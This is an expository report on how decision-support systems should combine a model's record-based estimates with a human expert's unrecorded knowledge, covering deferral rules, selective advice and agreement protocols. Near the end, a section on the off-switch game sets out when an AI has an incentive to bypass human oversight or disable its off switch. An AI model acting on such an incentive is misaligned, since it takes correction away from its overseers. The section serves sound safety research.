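If t is 50%, the likelihood ratio a sign needs to bring a patient up to t is 2.3 for a patient at 30%, 9 for a patient at 10%, and 49 for a patient at 2%. The advisor could name several fairly ordinary signs for the first patient, but for the last it should mention only something as decisive as a hip cast. These ratios have to hold among patients with the same record.

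The records leave these signs out, so the advisor would have to get their ratios from medical research, or from a sample of cases in which doctors recorded what they saw before anyone knew the outcome. No list of exceptions will be complete, and a doctor told to look for breathlessness may pay less attention to everything else. The advisor could reduce that risk by giving examples and also saying how strong the evidence needs to be, but the doctor would then have to judge the strength of an unlisted sign herself.

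## Should the advisor ask what the human would do before it advises?

A doctor who can't say how strong a sign is can usually still say what she would do about it. Her intended decision (what she would do without advice) depends on everything she has noticed, including things she couldn't put into words. An advisor that asks for it first gets a one-word summary of evidence missing from the record, which can be useful even if the doctor is wrong.

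### A doctor who misreads the sign

Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and half of them have a sign that only the doctor can see. Of the patients with the sign, 40% recover if treated and 60% if not. Of the patients without it, 60% recover if treated and 40% if not. The doctors misinterpret the sign and treat exactly the patients who have it, so only 40 of the 100 recover.

A trial that assigned treatment by coin toss would find a 50% recovery rate both with and without treatment. An advisor with only the record and the trial has no reason to prefer either option. But it can ask the doctor what she intends and recommend the opposite, without knowing what the sign is. The patients without the sign then get the treatment, and 60% of all the patients recover.

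If the doctors read the sign correctly, they would treat only the patients without it, and 60% would recover. The advisor should then tell them to do what they intended. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, so the advisor also needs to know how patients fare when doctors make the decisions.

The idea goes back to *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015), which illustrates it with a dishonest casino. The law requires the casino's two slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. The casino has learned that a player's choice of machine depends on whether he is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. It sets the machines to detect both and to pay least on the one he is about to choose. A sober player wins 10% of the time on the machine he chooses and would win 50% of the time on the other. For a drunk player, the figures are 20% and 40%.

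Half the players are drunk, so ordinary players win 15% of the time. Government inspectors, who send people to a machine at random, measure a win rate of exactly 30%. A player who knew all this could win 45% of the time by always switching to the machine he didn't want.

In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning algorithm that looked for the better machine had about 150 fewer wins than the best strategy would have had, because each machine pays out 30% of the time on average. An algorithm that also used the player's intended choice fell short by about 11 wins. Giving that algorithm data at the start on how ordinary players had done cut the shortfall to about one win.

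### Follow, reverse or ignore

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, developed this into a general method for a single choice between two treatments. They call the best rule that uses both the record and the intended decision "superoptimal". On average, it does at least as well as both the doctors and the best rule based on the record alone.

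The proof is short. Among all the rules that can use the record and the intention, one ignores the intention and goes by the record, and another does whatever the doctor intends. The best rule in the whole set can't be worse than either of them. If no unrecorded fact influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes, the intention adds nothing, and the best rule goes by the record. (So a benefit from using intentions is itself a sign of unrecorded evidence, much like the tests of expertise that Alur and colleagues developed.)

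Let a be the treatment the doctor intends, with 1 for treating and 0 for not treating, and let higher values of Y be better. For a patient with record x, the rule is to follow her intention if

E[Y | x] ≥ E[Y(1 − a) | x],

and otherwise to do the opposite. The left side is the average result when doctors decide for patients with this record. The right side is the average if all those patients got the option she *doesn't* intend. The patients for whom doctors would have chosen that option anyway get it on both sides, so they cancel out. What remains is a comparison, among patients like hers, between what she intends and the alternative.

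The table applies the rule to the example above and to the severe and mild cases from the discussion of missing records.

| Example | Doctors decide | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors misread the sign | 40% recover | 50% | 50% | Do the opposite |
| Doctors read the sign correctly | 60% recover | 50% | 50% | Follow the doctor |
| Severe and mild cases | 69% survive | 75% | 60% | Treat everyone |

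If the doctors' results are better than both blanket policies, the advisor should recommend what the doctor intends to do, and if they are worse than both, it should recommend the opposite. If they fall in between, the better blanket policy is the best choice whatever the doctor intends, so the advisor doesn't need to ask her. A hospital can therefore work out in advance for which records asking is worth a doctor's time.

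When an analysis suggests that doctors should do the opposite of what they think best, Stensrud and colleagues see this mainly as a warning that something is wrong. Their example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a 19th-century Hungarian doctor. In their telling, doctors sent women they expected to have complications to elite teaching wards, where more of them died of childbed fever because doctors came from autopsies with unwashed hands. Sending those women elsewhere would have saved lives, but once doctors washed their hands, there was no longer a reason to reverse their admission decisions.

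### What the hospital has to know

The rule needs data on how patients with the same record fare when doctors decide, which ordinary hospital files show. It also needs data on how those patients would fare if all were treated and if none were, which usually takes a randomised trial or an instrumental variable. Both sources must describe the same population, and doctors must sometimes choose each option for patients with that record.

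With only two options, subtraction gives the rest. In the misread-sign example, the trial implies that 50 of the 100 patients would recover if nobody got treatment. The 50 patients whom doctors leave untreated account for 20 of those recoveries. The other 30 must come from the 50 whom doctors would treat, so 60% of that group would recover without treatment, compared with 40% with it.

This fails with three or more options, because the people who didn't intend a given treatment didn't all intend the same alternative. Bareinboim and colleagues suggest stopping people just before they act, recording what they were about to do, and then randomising, so that the intention becomes one more fact in the record. Some medical studies, called patient preference trials, already ask people which of two treatments they prefer before assigning them to one, the other, or their preferred one.

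An ordinary trial doesn't record what the doctors would have done, so its data alone can't identify a superoptimal rule or guarantee that the best rule found will do better than the doctors. If a developer learned a rule from hospital files by assuming no hidden fact influenced both treatment and outcome, a doctor who says she has useful private evidence is disputing that assumption.

Knowing what people intend to do can sometimes settle a question that the recorded data leave open. Stensrud and colleagues revisit a trial in northern Sumatra, where 450 villages were randomly offered either vitamin A for young children or nothing. Many families didn't take up the offer, so the effect of giving the vitamin to every child could be anything from a 19-percentage-point drop in survival to a 0.5-point rise. But nobody in the other villages could get the vitamin, so we can estimate its effect on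 the children who would take it if offered. It raised their survival by about 0.3 points.

The guarantee applies to the true best rule, which a hospital can only estimate, and another study shows how uncertain the estimates can be. Stensrud and colleagues used data on 13,011 deteriorating patients at 48 British hospitals, where doctors decided whether to admit each patient to intensive care within four hours. Their instrument was whether the unit was fuller than usual. Under the doctors' own decisions, 86% of patients survived the next seven days. Estimated survival was 93% (95% confidence interval 40% to 100%) under the best rule based on the record, and 97% (77% to 100%) under the rule that also used the doctors' decisions. Given these intervals, either rule might be worse than the doctors.

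The study also shows that how much a doctor's intention reveals about a patient depends on the circumstances. A doctor with plenty of free beds may admit almost everyone, whereas a doctor with few beds admits only those who seem gravely ill. "I would admit her" is therefore stronger evidence of grave illness when few beds are free, and an advisor that knows how full the unit is can make better use of the answer.

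### Taking over partway

Treatment often involves a series of decisions, and an advisor could ask the doctor what she intends to do before each one. In theory, asking every time gives the best results. But once the advisor has overruled her, the patient is on a course she didn't choose, and hospital records don't show what doctors would intend to do next in that situation. She also has little reason to think hard about an answer that nobody will act on.

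In *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) propose a system that leaves the doctor in charge until taking over has a better expected result than letting her go ahead. The system makes this comparison before each decision, using the record, what the doctor has done so far and what she is about to do. Once it takes over, it makes that decision and all later ones without asking her again. The takeover can come at a different point for each patient, or never.

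The calculation of the best point to take over works backwards from the last decision, so the value of waiting includes the chance to take over later. Because the possible rules include never taking over and taking over at the start, the best rule does at least as well on average as the doctor alone or an algorithm that decides everything from the record.

This arrangement makes most sense when the doctor's extra evidence matters early and the record becomes more informative later, for example once it shows how the patient responded to the first drug. Similarly, in a 1998 trial of computerised blood-thinner dosing by Laurendeau and colleagues, doctors chose the doses for 79% of the patients in the computer group for the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for them to trust it. Clotting levels were closer to target in the computer group than under standard care, though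 this doesn't show that three weeks was the right time to switch.

With two decisions in a row, finding the right time requires data on what happens when a doctor makes the first and the second is randomized. Standard trials randomize both, and hospital records only show what happens when doctors make both. Laurendeau and colleagues prove that combining these two sources isn't enough without further assumptions. They suggest a trial that patients enter at random times, with their doctors making the decisions until then. If differences between patients are ignored, this trial would need seven groups for two decisions with two options each, instead of the usual four.

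Their main example is chronic back pain. A real trial assigned 630 patients to either the drug duloxetine or a self-care programme, and three months later to either exercise and manual therapy or a psychological therapy. The trial didn't record what doctors would have recommended, so the researchers simulated patients instead.

| Who decides | Original simulation | Modified simulation |
|---|---|---|
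| Doctors | 9.80 | 8.64 |
| Algorithm using the record | 9.88 | 10.55 |
| Doctors, then the algorithm | 10.10 | 11.23 |

The modified version changed how strongly a hidden fact alters each treatment's effect. Some of the resulting scores are impossible for a real patient, because the scale is supposed to run from 0 to 10, with 10 the best. The simulations show that the method can find a hidden advantage built into the data, but they aren't evidence about back pain.

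### Doctors who know how the system works

The guarantee assumes that "I would treat" means the same as it did in the data. Suppose the doctors who misread the sign learn that the system reverses their answers. If they still trust their own judgment, they can say "don't treat" whenever they want to treat. The system then recommends what they wanted to do anyway, and recovery falls from 60% back to 40%. Careless answers do less damage. If half the answers are coin tosses, 55% of patients recover.

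Doctors have less reason to misreport if the system usually follows them. Stensrud and colleagues also suggest asking doctors what they would have done before they heard about the study's results, though this relies on their honesty and memory. Initiation regimes reduce the problem by carrying out the doctor's choices until the system takes over, but the doctor may still disguise the choice that would trigger the takeover.

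The advisor can also give its advice for each possible intention, so the doctor doesn't have to reveal hers. For example, it might display "if you were going to admit this patient, go ahead; if you weren't, reconsider". She then gains nothing by lying. But she can ignore the advice, and Stensrud and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't cover what she does next.

It seems sensible for the advisor to ask the doctor what she would do before showing her its estimate. If she sees the estimate first, she may anchor on it, starting from that number and adjusting too little, so her answer would contain less of her own evidence. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) cites some evidence that people forecasting from past data anchor and adjust, but leaves open how far this applies to professional economic forecasters. However, a doctor who has just committed herself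 to an answer may be harder to persuade. Researchers could test this in a trial by recording her intention before and after the advice.

Doctors can also change how they read the sign. If they learn to read it correctly but the system keeps reversing their decisions, recovery falls to 40%, compared with 60% if the system left those decisions alone. The 2025 paper *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* models people who learn from repeated work with an algorithm, and doctors have an obvious reason to learn when an advisor reverses their decisions. A rule that follows the doctors' intentions is more stable, because the study has just confirmed that they were right. The record-only rule doesn't depend on how doctors form their intentions, so it's less exposed to this problem.

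Differences between doctors can hide the value of asking. If half of them misread the sign and half read it correctly, 50% of patients recover overall, the same as in the trial, and the doctors' intentions seem uninformative. An advisor that knew which doctor was answering could follow those who read the sign correctly and reverse the choices of those who misread it, but it would need enough past cases from each doctor.

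### Asking for a fact or an adjustment

A doctor's yes-or-no intention leaves out a lot, and it mixes her evidence with her goals and her reading of the chart. The advisor also learns little from it when doctors nearly always make the same choice, as they did with the bleeding patients.

The advisor could instead ask about the sign itself. Conversational assistants can do this in ordinary language, though this has its own problems. The answer is more specific, but the advisor may have no data on what the sign means. Hospitals do have years of records of doctors' decisions, which can serve as a proxy for signs that nobody wrote down.

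When the task is to predict a number, the advisor can ask the human how much to adjust its forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares asking people for their own forecast with asking them for a "private information adjustment", which is how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information they have that it doesn't use. In both cases the algorithm takes the answer as an input and makes the final forecast.

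The shop manager knows about an advance order for 60 extra units, and the algorithm expects ordinary sales of 100. If she always underestimates ordinary sales by 30, she forecasts 130. A system that has learned her habit can add back the 30 and work out that the order is for 60. But if her estimate of ordinary sales is randomly 30 too high or 30 too low, she forecasts 190 or 130, and the system can't separate her error from the order. Asking her only for the adjustment gives the system the 60 directly.

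Ibrahim and colleagues prove this more generally. Asking for the adjustment gives better predictions when people make random errors, and the two questions do equally well when people are perfectly consistent. The advantage grows with the random error in how people use the facts the algorithm already has. It shrinks with the random error in how they use their private facts, since that error affects both answers. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these conclusions.

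People may still adjust for facts the algorithm has already counted, as the Danish doctors did with test results. Business forecasters' adjustments also have a mixed record. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes four large supply-chain companies where downward adjustments improved accuracy more than upward ones, and large adjustments more than small ones. One plausible reason is that people need a definite fact to justify a large cut, whereas small changes and increases may come from habit or hope. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) also notes that people adjusting forecasts manually can overreact and make changes that nobody documents.

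*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews laboratory studies in which people could tell whether extra information was useful but didn't give it the best weight. That is a reason to let the system learn the weight from past results. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen found in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (2023) that repeatedly reweighting human judgments and model predictions in this way was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast themselves.

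### Exchanging estimates until they agree

The advisor could trade estimates back and forth with the doctor instead of asking once. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two perfect reasoners start with the same beliefs, and each one's current probability is common knowledge (both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on), the two probabilities must be equal. Later work showed that they can reach this agreement by taking turns announcing their current probabilities, without describing their evidence.

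No doctor reasons perfectly, so *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) assumes a form of calibration instead. The model gives a probability, the doctor replies with hers, the model revises its own, and so on until the two are within a small distance ε of each other. Each side's estimates must be correct on average given the other's last message. For example, among the patients for whom the doctor has just said 70% and the model now says 60%, 60% should deteriorate.

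If both sides meet this condition over a long run of cases, then in all but a share δ of them they agree after at most

1/(ε²δ)

messages. Each time a calibrated speaker moves away from the other's last estimate by more than ε, the mean squared error over those cases falls by at least ε². The error starts no higher than 1 and can't go below zero, so this can't continue for long in many cases. It also means that the final estimates are more accurate than the ones either side started with.

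The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the evidence is, but it is far from practical. Agreement to within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases could take 1,000 messages. If the two sides exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, the bound falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 messages when ε is a tenth of the range of possible payoffs. Real conversations might end much sooner, since these are worst-case bounds.

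Two sides can also agree without having pooled what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that amounts to two people each seeing a different coin toss and predicting whether the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, although together they could have answered with certainty.

The exchange pools their evidence well enough to match the accuracy of the best model in a chosen class if two further conditions hold. First, whenever some model in that class can beat a constant guess using both sides' facts, at least one side must be able to do slightly better than a constant guess using only its own facts. The coins fail this condition because neither is any use alone. Weighted sums meet it because each fact moves the prediction by the same amount whatever the other facts are. Second, both sides must make good use of their own facts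 throughout the exchange, which is a stronger requirement than calibration.

Neither paper tests these theorems on doctors. A model can learn to meet the calibration condition with any partner, but the doctor has to meet it too, and people who double-count evidence don't. Suppose a patient's chart puts the risk at 30%, and the doctor says 72% when the correct figure is 46%. A model that has seen enough of the doctor's past answers can reply with 46%. If the doctor still insists on 72%, the two never agree, but the model's reply has already used what the doctor saw.

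## When should the advisor leave the case to the human or say nothing?

Asking a doctor questions takes her time, and sometimes it is better for the advisor not to intervene. Under a deferral rule, the system decides some cases itself and leaves the rest to the human. An advisor that can stay silent leaves every decision to the human but gives advice only in some cases.

### Comparing two error rates

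The basic deferral rule compares what the human and the model would each lose, on average, in cases with the same record x. The system hands the case over if

(human's expected loss given x) + (cost of her time) < (model's expected loss given x).

If every mistake counts as 1, these losses are error rates. Suppose the model is wrong for about 20% of patients with a certain record and the doctor for about 12%. The doctor would then make about eight fewer mistakes per 100 patients. If the hospital would accept at most five extra mistakes per 100 patients to save her time, she should get these cases, but if it would accept ten, the model should keep them.

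Unrecorded evidence affects this rule only through the 12%. The doctor may do well because she can see how breathless a patient is or because she reads the chart better than the model, and the rule treats both the same way. It also can't identify the patients in whom she would notice something unrecorded, because their records look like everyone else's. If the model misjudges 5% of patients with another record and the doctor misjudges 10%, the rule assigns all patients with that record to the model, including any whose broken leg she would have spotted at once. To catch those patients, a doctor must see them and be able to override the model.

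Models that can decline to answer go back to the 1950s, but the older methods apply the same penalty to every refusal, whoever takes over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that fixed penalty with the human's actual loss and called the result learning to defer. Suppose a model is bad at recognising a rare, unpigmented form of skin cancer. If it deferred based only on its own confidence, it would pass those cases to a doctor, but it should keep them if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

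Madras and colleagues tested the idea with simulated decision-makers. In one test, which involved predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the simulated human also had a fact hidden from the model: whether each defendant later reoffended *violently*. The human's error rate was 24%, and the model's was 29%. In a harder test, they also reversed 30% of the human's predictions for younger defendants, which made the human less accurate than the model overall. The best system still used both, and it deferred to the human more often on older defendants, for whom the human's predictions were reliable. This shows that the method works when the human has useful information that the model lacks. But the hidden fact was part of the outcome itself, which is far better evidence than a judge gets from a defendant's manner.

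### Training the model and the rule together

When a model is too simple to be good at everything, a developer can go wrong by training it to be as accurate as possible and only then working out where the human does better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explains why.

Suppose 60% of patients are of type A and 40% are of type B. A simple model can be right for 90% of one type, but then it is right for only 50% of the other. The doctor is right for 95% of type A and 60% of type B. A model trained alone will specialise in type A because that type is more common.

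| Model's speciality | Model alone | Who takes type A | Who takes type B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 74% | doctor | doctor | 81% |
| Type B | 66% | doctor | model | 93% |

The model that performs worse alone works better with the doctor, because it is good at the cases the doctor finds hard. A flexible enough model trained on enough data could be good at both types of case, and then training the two parts separately would do no harm.

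Mozannar and Sontag train both parts at once by adding "hand over" to the model's list of possible answers. For each past case, the training penalty is

−log p(correct answer) − 1(human was right) × log p(hand over),

where p is the share of its confidence that the model puts on each answer. "Hand over" therefore earns credit whenever the human got the case right. They prove that minimising this penalty leads to the basic rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. If the most likely answer is right 80% of the time and the human 72%, the model ends up with scores of 0.80/1.72 = 0.47 for that answer and 0.72/1.72 = 0.42 for handing over, so it keeps the case.

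The developer needs past cases in which the human decided and someone later found out whether she was right. Selective labels make that hard in court.

An expert's error rate can also understate how useful she is. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) considers forecasters whose mistakes are predictable. Suppose a system's temperature forecasts have a mean squared error of 9. An outside forecaster is always about 4 degrees too high, with an additional random error of about 1 degree, so her mean squared error is 16 + 1 = 17. The basic rule would never consult her, but subtracting 4 from her forecasts cuts that error to 1. The system has to consult her for a while to learn this correction, though, and her early results look bad. The paper's method therefore rates an expert more favourably while the correction is still uncertain. Under its assumptions, the total shortfall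 over T cases grows only slightly faster than the square root of T, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero.

### Who is on duty?

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. One expert in ten is right 90% of the time, and the other nine are right 70% of the time. A randomly chosen expert is right 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72% of the time, so a rule that doesn't account for which expert is deciding should leave every case to the model.

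If the rule can take into account which expert is on duty, it can hand over cases when the good expert is there and keep the rest, which gives 81% accuracy. Accuracy rises to 90% if the hospital can send every case to a good expert. The average of 72% doesn't show this, just as the average across bail judges didn't show that a few did better than the algorithm.

A system needs many cases to identify the good experts. Suppose a new expert gets 18 of her first 20 cases right. That result is about ten times as likely from a good expert as from an ordinary one, but good experts are rare, so the chance that she is good is only about 53%. Her expected accuracy is then just under 81%, barely enough to justify handing her any cases. The system also has to hand her some cases before it has this evidence, or get the evidence from decisions she made elsewhere.

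Some later methods choose among several named experts, while others defer to an expert drawn from a population, according to the history in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025).

### When the model's own figures may be wrong

Applying the basic rule requires knowing both the model's expected loss and the human's. For a treatment decision, past records contain the results of the human's choices, but the model's results have to be estimated, and unobserved confounding can distort that estimate.

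Gao and Yin use this difference. In their example from earlier, the doctor's decisions are worth 1.2 points per patient. Treating everyone looks worth 1.6 in the records, but it is really worth only 1.0. Their method calculates the worst value that a given limit Γ on hidden influence allows, which for treating everyone in this example is 8/(4 + Γ).

| Γ | Worst value of treating everyone | Who should decide, if the doctor is worth 1.2 |
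|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 1.60 | algorithm |
| 2 | 1.33 | algorithm |
| 4 (the truth here) | 1.00 | doctor |

The rule gives the right choice once Γ is above about 2.7. It can also account for the doctor's time. If it deducts 0.3 points for that time, her involvement is worth only 0.9 points, and the algorithm should treat everyone even when Γ is 4.

But this caution favours whoever makes the decisions now. Suppose the doctor decides each patient's treatment by tossing a coin, which is worth 0.75 points. Treating everyone is still worth 1.0, and the records now show this correctly. An analyst who keeps Γ at 4 just in case calculates a worst-case value of 0.4 for treating everyone, and so leaves the doctor in charge. To replace her, the hospital would need a trial or some other outside evidence about Γ.

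Gao and Yin also prove that if Γ is large enough to cover the true influence and the worst-case estimate shows an improvement over the doctors, then the improvement is real, given enough data. A hospital can run the same check against a fixed policy such as treating nobody.

Their simulations covered an invented population, home-equity loans and stroke treatment. The method did best when Γ was close to the truth. When they set it too high, the gains shrank but didn't disappear. In the invented population, the hidden fact was which option would turn out better for each person, so the simulated humans were well informed by design. A further test used the judgements of five real people who had labelled scientific sentences, but the researchers created the confounding by deleting some cases. These tests don't measure how much real doctors know. The method doesn't assume that doctors are well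 informed, though, because its estimate of their performance is based only on the results they got.

### Speaking only when it helps

In all these systems, the model makes some decisions alone. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) instead leaves every decision to the human and lets the system choose when to offer advice.

Data from an earlier experiment gave them good reason to try this. People had predicted whether defendants would break their release terms, then seen an algorithm's prediction and could revise their own. In 36% of cases, the person's first prediction was strictly better than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those, seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's worse.

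Noti and Chen trained a second model on 6,250 past predictions by 250 people. It uses the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first answer to predict whether the estimate is likely to be closer to the truth than the answer. If so, the person sees the estimate. Otherwise the first answer stands. They tested this on 1,096 online workers, who each assessed 50 defendants. The table converts the published scores into mean squared errors.

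| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Mean squared error | Estimate adopted exactly, when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | – |
| Always, after a first answer | 0.230 | 31% |
| At random, about a third of the time | 0.245 | 68% |
| When the trained model expected it to help | 0.219 | 74% |
| Whenever it really was closer to the truth | 0.175 | 72% |
| *Algorithm alone* | *0.199* | – |

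Selective advice did better than constant advice, although people received it in only 37% of cases. The next-to-last policy can't be used in practice, because it requires knowing what each defendant did, but it shows how much results could improve if the advisor chose better when to give advice.

The results with selective advice are less impressive in absolute terms. People who got it scored about 0.22, which someone could have matched by answering "30%" every time, since about a third of the defendants broke their terms. They did beat the algorithm on a second measure, plain distance from the outcome, but that measure has the flaw described with the radiologists. Here, someone who answered "0%" every time would have beaten everybody on it. Selective advice also reduced one kind of mistake but increased another, a trade a court might not want. Compared with constant advice, the share of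 harmless defendants rated as risky fell from 38% to 23%, while the share of risky defendants rated as safe rose from 42% to 51%.

The large difference in how readily people adopted the advice may matter more than the difference in accuracy. Among people who saw estimates at random times, those who saw fewer followed them more closely. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people stop paying attention to advice that is always there, though their experiment can't establish the cause.

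Constant advice also changed people's first answers. The algorithm never predicted a risk of 0%, but people without advice did in 10.5% of cases, and they were more accurate than usual in those cases. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost stopped predicting 0%, while those with selective advice still did so 11% of the time. An advisor that sometimes stays silent may therefore help preserve a person's own judgement as well as her attention. That would be valuable at a patient's bedside, but these workers were reading short descriptions and had little evidence that the algorithm lacked beyond the defendant's race and gender.

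### Choosing what to show, and to whom

Noti and Chen's policy predicts whether the algorithm will be closer to the truth than the person. That isn't quite the same as whether showing its estimate will improve her decision, since she may ignore good advice or misuse it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, target the second question. They define the value of showing a piece of information as

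(people's error rate without it) − (people's error rate with it),

for cases like the one at hand. If the system may show the information in only a limited share of cases, the best policy picks those with the highest values and never shows it where the value is negative.

They tested the selective policy on human decisions from earlier studies. People judging whether emails were fraudulent were right about 79% of the time without a model's prediction and 76% with it. The selective policy reached about 81% by showing the prediction in up to 30% of cases. In a second task, people identified objects in noisy images, and the policy decided when to show them a short list of likely answers. Always showing the list was much better than never showing it (85% against 77%), and the selective policy added only about a point. The two-point gain on the email task is fragile because it comes from only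 about 200 test emails. The two image figures come from separate experiments with different people, so something other than the lists may explain part of that gap.

On the emails, a simpler policy of showing the prediction when a case looked uncertain never did better than giving no advice. Advice may not help even when a case is hard.

In two new studies with 545 people, participants either received information when the policy chose or decided for themselves when to request it. On images, they did better when the policy chose (80% against 77%). On emails there was no significant difference (82% against 83%), perhaps because people followed the prediction 85% of the time when they hadn't asked for it, compared with 96% when they had. The participants and the policy saw the same emails and images. In a clinic, a doctor can ask for advice because of something only she has noticed, so letting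 people choose may work relatively better there.

If several experts are available, the value of a piece of information depends on who gets it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses the expert and the information together. For example, suppose one doctor is wrong 20% of the time alone and 18% with a patient's full history, while another is wrong 25% of the time alone and 10% with the history. If fetching the history adds a penalty of 5 percentage points, the best choice is the second doctor with the history, for a total of 15 points. A system that first picked the doctor who is better alone would end up with 20 points.

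Training a system to choose both an expert and whether to give that expert extra information can lead it to pick the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But one natural training method compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 and picks the second, because the first expert's high loss with the information counts against it even though nobody would use that option. The paper's own method avoids this error. In its tests the experts were all models, and the improvements over the best existing method were small, so the results are only weak evidence so far about how it would work with doctors.

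### The argument from the off switch

AI safety researchers have a more general argument for leaving decisions to people. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to decide whether to stop it. The robot has the same goal as the human but is uncertain how much the action is worth to her.

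Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +12 or −8. Acting immediately yields 2 on average. If the robot instead waits for someone who knows the action's value, she allows it at +12 and stops it at −8, which yields 6 on average. Waiting for a person who always chooses correctly never does worse than acting or switching off, for the same reason that free information can't hurt someone who uses it properly.

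If she makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting yields an expected 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 40% this falls to 2, and waiting no longer has an advantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

The 40% depends on what is at stake and on how sure the robot is. When acting is worthwhile on average, waiting is better only if

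e < L/(L + G),

where G is the possible gain times its probability (here 6) and L is the possible loss times its probability (here 4). If the chance of +12 were 90%, the person would have to be wrong less than 7% of the time. An overconfident system will therefore wait too seldom. If it puts the chance at 90% when it is really 50%, it will bypass people whom it ought to consult.

This supports leaving a decision to someone who can usually tell the good cases from the bad ones. It doesn't show that any particular judge or doctor can, and the bail studies suggest that many judges can't. It also doesn't support silence, because the robot announces its proposed action before it waits, and nothing in the game suggests that the human would decide better without hearing the robot's reasons.

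Keeping quiet can undermine the argument for deferring to the human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, and proves that the AI may then have an incentive to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, suppose a test result that only the system has seen means the action is worth +12 in one kind of case and +1 in another, and the two kinds are equally likely. The human can tell which kind she is facing, but without the result she would stop the second. Waiting for her decision yields 6 on average, while acting without her yields 6.5. If the system shows her the result, she allows the action in both cases, and the system no longer has a reason to bypass her.

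*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes one penalty for asking and another for the human's intervention. If asking subtracts 1 and intervention subtracts 2, and the human intervenes half the time, waiting in the original example yields 6 − 1 − (½ × 2) = 4, which is still better than 2. Waiting would be no better if the penalties were large enough or the possible loss small enough.

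Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit: the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the answer some other way, it might do better to disable its off switch, find out and then decide. A system that always lets people stop it can also still do harm if they stop the wrong things. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states formally that staying responsive to human intervention and being beneficial on average are logically independent.

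### Someone who knows more but wants something else

The off-switch game assumes that both sides want the same thing. Economists have long studied what to do when they don't, as when a company relies on a manager who knows more about a project but has her own aims. In the 1970s, Bengt Holmström set out the problem of how much freedom the company should give her, known as the delegation problem.

Suppose that, based on the record, a patient's ideal dose is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 mg. The doctor can see the ideal dose exactly but prefers to give 10 mg more, perhaps because undertreated patients complain. The hospital wants to minimise the squared difference between the dose given and the ideal dose.

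| Who sets the dose | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Advisor, from the record alone (always 50 mg) | 833 |
| Advisor, after asking the doctor | 308 |
| Doctor | 100 |
| Doctor, with a maximum of 90 mg | 87 |

Leaving the dose to the doctor is much better than asking her and then deciding. If the advisor took her answer at face value, she would add 10 mg to the ideal dose when reporting it, and if the advisor subtracted 10, she would add 20. She can credibly report only whether the ideal dose is above or below 30 mg, after which the advisor gives 65 or 15. When the ideal dose is exactly 30, she wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so she has no reason to lie about whether the ideal dose is above or below 30. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a decision-maker does better to hand over control than to ask for a report, provided the difference in aims is small compared with the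 uncertainty.

More generally, if the doctor's preferred dose is off by b on average and she also makes random errors with variance s², the hospital should leave the dose to her rather than fix it from the record when

b² + s² < variance of the ideal dose given the record.

The right-hand side measures how much the record leaves unknown, and the left-hand side measures the error caused by her aims and her inconsistency. A better record can reverse the answer. If new tests narrowed the range to 30 mg, the variance would fall to 75, and a doctor who always gives 10 mg too much would do worse than the advisor even though she still knows more.

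A maximum dose helps a little because it restrains the doctor only near the top of the range, where her preference does harm and her knowledge matters less. This is a middle course between deferring and deciding, since the advisor uses the record to set limits and the doctor chooses freely within them. But the limits also apply in the rare case that the record doesn't cover, and the whole calculation depends on the hospital's aim being the right one. The Colorado child protection workers had aims that the score left out, but that was no reason to take the decision away from them.

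## What should a conversational assistant do when the user holds the missing facts?

A hospital can learn over many cases how much to trust a doctor's choice of dose. A conversational assistant usually has no such record of the user, who might be a nurse or a worried parent. But unlike a risk score, it can ask them about anything and understand a reply in their own words.

The user often doesn't know which facts matter. A doctor at the bedside knows that breathlessness is worth noticing, but someone with a bad headache may not think to mention that it came on within seconds, and the assistant can't tell from their silence whether it did.

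### Members of the public with a chatbot

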